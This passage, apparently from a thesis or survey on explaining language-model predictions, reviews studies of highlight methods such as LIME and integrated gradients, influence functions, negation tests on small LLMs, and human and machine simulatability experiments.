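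*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferring a model's behavior from integrated gradients or SHAP can be no more accurate than random guessing. The proof covers any method whose scores add up to the change in output and whose scores for a sum of models are the sums of the separate scores. It applies to neural networks and other moderately flexible models, not just toy models. These methods may still work in some cases, but a person who sees only the highlights has no guarantee that they will help. Bilodeau and colleagues add that running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs can work better, once it is clear what the person wants to know.

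Han and colleagues tested their argument by comparing highlights with influential training examples. They used *influence functions*, which estimate how the model's confidence in an answer would change if a given example were missing from its training data. For the example about the manager and the secretary, BERT correctly output entailment, but the training examples that most supported this answer had little to do with encouragement. One paired "Because you're having fun" with an identical hypothesis. The influential examples shared word overlap between premise and hypothesis. This suggests that BERT may have been right for the wrong reason, which highlights on single words would not have revealed.

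The researchers then deleted one word at a time from test items and checked how many of the most influential training examples stayed the same. They expected the biggest change after deleting the word that a simpler gradient-based highlighting method identified as most supporting the model's answer.

| Deleted word | Film reviews: examples unchanged | NLI: examples unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | 65.2% | 46.0% |
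| Middling | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most opposing | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The film reviews fit this expectation, but in NLI the biggest change came from deleting the word that most opposed the answer. Han and colleagues conclude that highlights and influential examples can explain an NLI model very differently. Their figures support highlights more than that conclusion suggests, because deleting a word with a highlight score at either extreme had a much larger effect than deleting one with a middling score. The highlights seem to have found words that mattered without reliably showing whether those words supported or opposed the answer. With only 30 NLI items and an approximate measure of influence, it is hard to say which method was at fault.

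### Pairs of words and phrases

Scoring pairs of words or phrases should help if the problem with highlights is that they leave out the relations between words. Sun (2026) gives this as the motivation for such methods in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) used SNLI and FEVER to compare these methods with methods that score single words.

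One study trained a second model to imitate BERT, with and without explanations in its input. On SNLI, the second model scored 84.7% at matching BERT without explanations. Marking the most important pair of phrases in the text with symbols, as identified by integrated gradients, raised the score by 4.2 points, while marking single words raised it by 1.3. This advantage for pairs disappeared when the same words and phrases were listed at the end of the text instead, which raised the score by 3.5 points for phrases and 3.7 for single words.

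The imitating model also saw explanations of the test items. Sun and colleagues considered this safe because highlights only repeat words from the input, but Pruthi and colleagues' film-review experiment showed that the position of highlights can reveal the answer.

Sun and colleagues also checked how well the words with the highest scores matched words that people had marked as reasons for the true label. For BERT on SNLI, integrated gradients had an average precision of 70.7%, compared with 76.3% for words chosen at random. It also did worse than random words on FEVER, and with a different model on both datasets. Prasad and colleagues compared their scores with random accounts but not with random words. Their ranking of the models may still be right, but a positive score is weak evidence that a model relies on the words people expect.

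Larger pieces of text can be more useful than single words, even without links. In the question-answering experiment in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, one language model predicted another model's answer to a new question about the same passage. Telling the predictor which word mattered most for the earlier answer changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, depending on the model it was predicting. Telling it which sentence mattered most raised its accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 points. The predictor already had the whole passage, so the gain came from having the right part pointed out.

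### LIME and model size

The highlights in the System X experiment came from LIME, not integrated gradients. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) examined how LIME's highlights change as models grow. The study applied LIME to four sizes of DeBERTaV3, from 22 million to 304 million parameters, using 100 items from each of two NLI datasets.

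The highlights were scored in two ways. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the model's probability for its answer falls when the highlighted words are deleted, averaged over deletions of the top 10%, 30% and 50% of words. A large fall suggests that the model depended on those words. *Intersection over union* is the number of words highlighted by both LIME and people in e-SNLI, divided by the number highlighted by either. If LIME and a person each highlight four words and share two, the score is 2/6, or 0.33.

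| Parameters | Accuracy, e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness, MultiNLI | Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | Overlap with people, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 92.0% | 0.785 | 0.726 | 0.282 |
| 44 million | 92.2% | 0.817 | 0.724 | 0.259 |
| 86 million | 93.1% | 0.796 | 0.764 | 0.254 |
| 304 million | 93.2% | 0.823 | 0.778 | 0.256 |

An overlap of 0.26 means that LIME and people shared about two in every five highlighted words, if they highlighted equally many. This is well above the roughly 0.1 expected by chance. The overlap didn't increase with model size, although the larger models performed better, and Heyen and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME's explanations are less faithful to what larger models actually do. That inference assumes that a more accurate model must rely more on the words people choose, and Prasad and colleagues' results give little support for this. The models'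 accuracy on e-SNLI also differed by only 1.2 points, so there was little improvement that the highlights could reflect.

The rise in comprehensiveness is uncertain too. Each average has a standard error of about 0.025, so if we treat the averages as independent, the difference between the smallest and largest models is only about one standard error on MultiNLI and one and a half on e-SNLI.

Heyen and colleagues also doubt that comprehensiveness works for neutral items, which generally scored lower than contradictions. In one neutral item, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The label is neutral because the premise doesn't say that the woman is the child's mother. Deleting "mother" and "daughter" from the hypothesis would probably leave the answer neutral, so these words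 would get a low score even if the model had depended on them.

Neutral items are generally hard to explain with highlights, because the reason for the label is often something the premise leaves out. A highlight on "mother" can't show whether the model predicted neutral because no word in the premise matches "mother" or because it has learned to associate "mother" with neutral. A person would need to know which it was to predict the model's answer when the premise does mention a mother.

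## Tests on language models, with people and with machine simulators

Highlighting the word "mother" can't show why a model labelled a pair neutral, but a written explanation could. General language models now handle inference along with most other text tasks, without needing to be fine-tuned on labelled pairs first. A user can enter a premise and a hypothesis, ask for a label, and ask the model to explain it.

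The reasons are either a *chain of thought*, the steps a model writes before it answers, or a *post-hoc explanation*, which comes after the answer and justifies it. Both are easier to read than a list of scored words, but neither necessarily describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether such reasons help people predict what the model will do next.

### Inference tests since 2025

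By late 2025, different kinds of model had close scores on SNLI. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) lists about 90% for a fine-tuned DeBERTa, 90.8% for RoBERTa and about 90% for Mistral-7B, a small general language model. The highest figure, 94.7%, is for a version of T5 with extra training on synthetic data. Researchers now mostly test language models on broader reasoning tasks, as *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) points out.

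One recent counterpart to the template suite covers only negation. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, filled sentence patterns with names, verbs and places to make items like this one:

- Premise: John did not visit PlaceA.
- Hypothesis: John visited PlaceA.

The label is contradiction. If the hypothesis is "John visited PlaceB", the label becomes neutral, because the premise is about a different event. In another version, the model reads three premises, only one of which concerns the event in the hypothesis. The table gives the accuracy of seven small open models.

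| Model | Same event | Different event | Three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 91.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

Nobody was asked to predict these models' answers, but the table shows that the results of such a test would depend heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 output entailment for nearly every item. Anyone who had seen a few of their answers could predict almost all the rest, while someone who expected the true label would be wrong on nearly every item about a different event. Granite is right on about half of those items, so an observer would need to know what determines its answer. Expecting the true label works almost perfectly for Qwen3-8B,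 so an experimenter would have to search for its rare mistakes to find out what people know about that model.

Qwen3-8B makes more of them on ordinary prose. Doan and colleagues also used 155 sets of four related MultiNLI pairs, in which adding or removing a negation changes the label in a regular way. Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2% of the pairs correctly and got all four right in 54.8% of the sets. The figures for Phi-4 Mini were 54.8% and 18.1%.

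Small changes of wording still change some models' scores. On the template items, Phi-4 Mini scored 92.3% when the negation was "did not", 85.2% when it was "didn't" and 98.5% when it was "did not ever". This is much milder than BERT's trouble with "before" and "earlier than". Qwen3-8B scored 99.8% with all six wordings. Doan and colleagues note that larger models may behave differently from the ones they tested.

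Old shortcuts also persist in language models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight models on damaged MultiNLI items, for example with the small grammatical words removed. In the three models that performed best on the damaged items, the damage generally reduced performance less on items that a reader could solve from the hypothesis alone. Removing the grammatical words reversed this advantage, which fits a shortcut that depends on words such as "not". All eight models showed the same shortcut pattern on items they had not seen, so a person who knows the pattern has some basis for predicting even an unfamiliar model.

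Other weaknesses differ from model to model. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on a related task, drawing conclusions from generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Models that scored above 90% overall mostly handled negation well. Among the weaker models, performance on the patterns with negation varied widely and in ways peculiar to each model, so experience with one would be a poor guide to another.

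### Twenty-eight people and a robot

These studies measured how well models do inference. The evidence on whether a model's written reasons help people predict its answers comes from a different task. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth asked 28 student volunteers to predict the answers of GPT-4, a model from 2023, to yes-or-no questions. Eighteen of the students used language models frequently, but only two knew much about methods for explaining them.

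Participants saw a starting question, a "robot's" answer to it and an altered version of the question. They predicted the robot's answer to the altered version, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasoning. Later they repeated the task with the robot's explanation of its first answer. One starting question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The robot said no. In the altered version, someone had modified the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The robot had explained its first answer by saying that Oscars have a different shape and would probably break, which doesn't settle how it would answer once the shape is right.

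Hong and Roth altered 50 starting questions in seven ways. Three of the ways left the wording to a language model. The other four followed ideas from linguistics:

- **Changing a quantity word:** "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- **Replacing a key term:** a question about outrunning a car becomes one about a sports car.
- **Adding a fact:** a question about whether an animal is a good pet now mentions that it is a large wild tiger.
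- **Reversing an assumption,** as with the modified Oscars.

The last column of the table shows how often, in the full dataset, the model's answer stayed the same when the question was altered. A participant who always expected the robot to repeat its first answer would score about that much.

| Alteration | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Model repeats its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
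| Quantity word changed | 82% | 84% | 60.3% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | 59.9% |
| Fact added | 76% | 82% | 65.1% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 48.3% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50.3% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 47.5% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% | 46.6% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | 54.0% |

People did well on the alterations that usually left the answer unchanged, but scored at or below chance on two of the others. The explanations added two points overall.

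If each row stands for 100 predictions, that is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Some predictions will have changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. If more than about 60 changed in total, a net gain of 15 could easily be chance. The evidence is even weaker because the seven versions of each starting question resemble one another.

Hong and Roth explain part of the result by a ceiling effect. When an altered question is nearly a paraphrase of the original, people expect the same answer and are usually right, so an explanation can't improve their predictions much. This fits the questions with changed quantity words, where participants started at 82% accuracy, but not the rest of the table, where explanations helped more when people already made fewer mistakes. On the questions with an added fact, explanations reduced mistakes by a quarter, from 24 to 18 per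 100 predictions. On the questions written by GPT-4, they reduced mistakes only from 54 to 53.

The participants' comments suggest a better reason. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the altered question. One participant read that the National School Lunch Program gives free or cheap lunches to *eligible* students, and concluded that the robot would not think lunch was guaranteed. Explanations helped less when the alteration changed a condition they didn't mention, and some misled participants. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

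Confidence rose much more than accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With explanations, people were between "confident" and "very confident" on average, but they were wrong more than a third of the time.

Everyone answered first without explanations and then with them, which makes both changes hard to interpret. By the second round, people had practised the task and already thought about the same questions, which could raise accuracy and confidence even if the explanations were useless. The order could also have hidden a benefit of the explanations, if people were tired or reluctant to abandon their first answers. A second group that answered twice without explanations would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of repetition. Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, six years earlier, also lacked such a group.

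### Machine judges on the same task

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo as a weaker judge and GPT-4.1 as a stronger one. Explanations helped both models far more than they helped people. The weaker judge improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger by 15.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. People had to guess when they didn't know, but the judges could decline to answer, and the study counted every refusal as wrong. An explanation could therefore raise a judge's score just by leading it to answer. The table averages the results for GPT-4's chains of thought over the seven alterations. Its last row shows what the results would be if each refusal were replaced by a guess with a 50% chance of being right.

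| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 52% → 85% | 64% → 81% |
| Correct, with refusals counted as wrong | 44% → 74% | 54% → 70% |
| Correct, with refusals as coin tosses | 68% → 81% | 72% → 79% |

On the last measure, the weaker judge gains 13 points and the stronger judge gains 7, less than half the original figures. Both gains are still larger than the two points people gained, although people saw only 50 sets and the judges answered many more questions.

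The judges were also poor at reproducing people's predictions. On the questions that both had answered, the published agreement rate is 60.1% without explanations and 59.1% with them, compared with the 50% expected if both answered yes or no at random. These published rates match the weaker judge's results. The stronger judge's agreement with people, averaged over the seven alterations, is about 57% in both rounds, so the judge that was better at predicting GPT-4 was, if anything, worse at reproducing people's predictions.

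On questions with a reversed assumption, the weaker judge agreed with people only 35% of the time without explanations and 30% when both had them. On questions with an added fact, the stronger judge's agreement with people fell from 66% without explanations to 48% with them. These figures are rough, because there are only about 50 questions of each type. Still, an experimenter who used either judge to predict which questions people would get wrong would often be mistaken.

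### A high score without any information

Other researchers have dropped the human participants altogether and measured *automated simulatability*, meaning how well a language model predicts another model. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, set out a procedure with three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a general explanation of the model.
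2. It sees examples with the model's outputs and, in some conditions, an explanation of each output.
3. It predicts the model's outputs for new examples, with no explanations, since these could give the answers away.

*ConSim* is designed for explanations based on *concepts*. A concept here is a pattern in the model's internal activity, shown to the simulator as the words that trigger it most strongly. The paper found that simulators ranked the methods for extracting concepts fairly consistently.

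A year later, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* and found two serious problems with it. None of their six datasets was for NLI. The tasks included sorting news stories by topic, naming the emotion in a short text and working out someone's occupation from a biography. In addition to concepts, they tested written reasons and scored words as explanations, with LIME as the main example of scored words. Four language models served as simulators.

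As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the model was wrong on half of the items, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5 on average. Yet some simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they knew only the task and the names of the classes, and had seen no explanations or model outputs.

A little algebra shows how odd this is. Let *c* be the share of the model's correct answers that the simulator matches, and *e* the share of its errors. Each makes up half of the test, so the score is

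$$s = \frac{c + e}{2}.$$

Since *c* can't be more than 1, *e* must be at least 2*s* − 1. For a score of 0.7, the simulator must therefore have matched at least 40% of the model's errors. If it matched 90% of the correct answers, it must have matched 50% of the errors.

The simulator most likely attempted the task itself and made many of the same mistakes as the model, since it had no information about the model from which to learn its errors. For example, both could classify the biography of a physician who spends most of the week operating as a surgeon's.

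Balancing a test stops people from scoring well by always giving the correct label, but they can still score well by making the same mistakes as the model. Hase and Bansal's participants predicted 69.7% of outputs correctly before they saw explanations, so by the same algebra they must have matched at least 39% of the model's errors. They had already seen some of the model's outputs, but some of the reviews the model got wrong may also have confused them. In NLI, a participant who reads an ambiguous pair in an unusual way could match a model's "error" without knowing anything about the model.

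### Explanations that made little difference

Explanations had less to add because the simulators could get so much of the score without them. Concepts usually raised the score by one to three percentage points in three of the four simulators. LIME raised it by less, and the gain was statistically significant in only one of those three, Qwen-3.5-9B. Written reasons didn't reliably help any of the three. In the fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of explanation lowered the average score.

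LIME was nominally the best of ten methods for scoring words, but its average lead over the others was at most 0.4 points, and none of the differences between the ten was significant. The simulator made so little use of highlights that the choice of highlighting method hardly affected the results.

Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solve the task from their own knowledge and make little use of the explanations. The clearest evidence comes from IMDB film reviews, where the simulators gave the true label more than 90% of the time even in the simplest condition, and therefore matched the model only about half of the time. The biographies provide further evidence. One method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence *against* the class. Yet the two methods had the same average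 score on that set of occupations.

To check whether the simulators had misunderstood the task, the researchers explicitly told them to reproduce another classifier's output, even where they would have answered differently. This generally made the scores worse.

The researchers acknowledge that these results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations may have contained little useful information. They helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators couldn't rely on knowing the answer.

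### Hiding the names of the classes

*ConSim* had already tried to stop simulators from solving the task directly, by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography then has to work out from the examples and explanations which label stands for "surgeon", so the explanations matter much more.

Explanations can help a simulator for the wrong reason, though. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately empty explanation, which was just the name of the class the model predicted, such as "surgeon". When class names are visible, this adds no information, and its average score was within 0.2 points of the score with no explanation. When they are hidden, the simulator can learn from the explanation that Class_0 means "surgeon" and go back to solving the task itself.

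When the class names were hidden, the empty explanation scored 2.2 points more than the best genuine concept method and 13.8 points more than no explanation. This is a new form of label leakage. The explanation reveals what the labels mean, which helps the simulator on every later item, even though it sees no explanation of those items. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't prevent this, because "scalpel" and "operating theatre" would identify the class almost as well.

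The researchers recommend five changes to tests of this kind:

- Include more of the model's errors than would occur naturally.
- Add an empty explanation that leaks the label, to check that genuine ones can beat it.
- Use several simulators, prefer the more capable ones and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test with enough random samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
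- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning, so larger ones might make better use of explanations. But a more capable simulator would also be better at solving the task, and that ability causes the problem.

Using BERT's stranger errors could avoid this problem. For example, BERT almost never outputs entailment on the birth-year items with "before" when entailment is the true label. Any competent simulator will solve such an item and predict entailment, so its initial score will be near zero. A large improvement could then come only from information about BERT. Easy items that the model reliably gets wrong would therefore test an explanation better than items that confuse everyone.

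### Written reasons against scored words

The results so far suggest that written reasons are hardly more useful than highlights. Another study by Hong and Roth, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a much larger benefit from one kind. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini, acting as the judge, was given a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, first without an explanation and then with one. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the right response was to say so.

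Chains of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on which of three models the judge was predicting. The most important sentence of the passage had helped less, and single words had made almost no difference. Post-hoc explanations added only 3 to 4.5 points. When another language model turned the scored evidence into a fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points.

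The advantage of chains of thought is surprising, because in the yes-or-no study the two forms had helped the machine judges about equally. The tasks may account for the difference. A chain of thought about a passage tends to restate the relevant facts, and those facts often bear on the next question about the same passage. For example, one second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The judge first predicted a date. It then read the chain of thought for a different question, which nearly answered this one by stating that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine. After reading it, the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

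Hong and Roth tested how much of the benefit depended on the particular model by showing the judge one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict a different model. Llama 3's chains of thought had improved predictions of Llama 3 itself by 24.0 points, and they improved predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore remained when the reasoning came from another model, which means the judge had learned mostly about the passage and less about the model.

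This comparison would improve almost any study of explanations. In the System X experiment, for example, some participants could have seen RoBERTa's highlights while predicting BERT's answers. If they had predicted as well as participants who saw BERT's own highlights, the highlights would have been helping people read the sentences rather than understand the model.

In her thesis, Sun compares highlights, written explanations and chains of thought. She argues that they have different strengths, so no single form or measure is enough for every purpose. She doesn't rank the three by how well they let people predict a model, and her prediction test, in which one model learned to imitate another, covered only highlights. The thesis also includes a user study on fact-checking, but participants judged whether a system's verdict was right rather than predicting the verdict.

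### Standing in for people

Machine simulators are attractive mainly because they are cheap. *ConSim* covered 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. No human study could compare so many methods, and a simulator that starts fresh with each prompt doesn't get tired or benefit from practice. Simulators are therefore useful for trying out an experiment before recruiting people. They can show that a test is too easy, that an explanation leaks the answer, or that another model's explanation works just as well.

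Machine simulators are much less reliable for predicting what people will do. A simulator's gain shows that an explanation contains usable information, but a person may overlook it, as the yes-or-no study suggests. Conversely, a simulator that can already sort biographies may gain nothing from an explanation that would help a person unfamiliar with the task. *ConSim* presents simulators as an approximation that can justify later studies with people but not replace them.

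A better stand-in for people might need to share their limitations. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) listened to 24 people think aloud as they predicted a model's outputs from tables of figures, and identified seven strategies. They then wrote a program that has an imperfect memory and chooses among these strategies by weighing each one's chance of being right against the time it takes.

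They compared the program's answers with those of 340 people, who predicted whether a model would rate a wine as good or a mushroom as edible. Some people saw a weight for each attribute, some a decision tree (a branching set of if-then rules) and some both. The program matched people's answers better than four simpler simulators, including a decision tree and a linear model. It also reproduced most of the main patterns in the human results. Weights helped people more with the wines, and rules helped them more with the mushrooms. People also found it harder to change an input to alter the output than to predict an output.

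In one of those patterns, people could use the rules while looking at them but did significantly worse when they had to remember them. The students who told Hase and Bansal that they couldn't recall what they had learned from the examples had the same difficulty. This pattern is easy to miss when a language model is the simulator, because the model usually has the whole explanation in its prompt and doesn't have to remember it.
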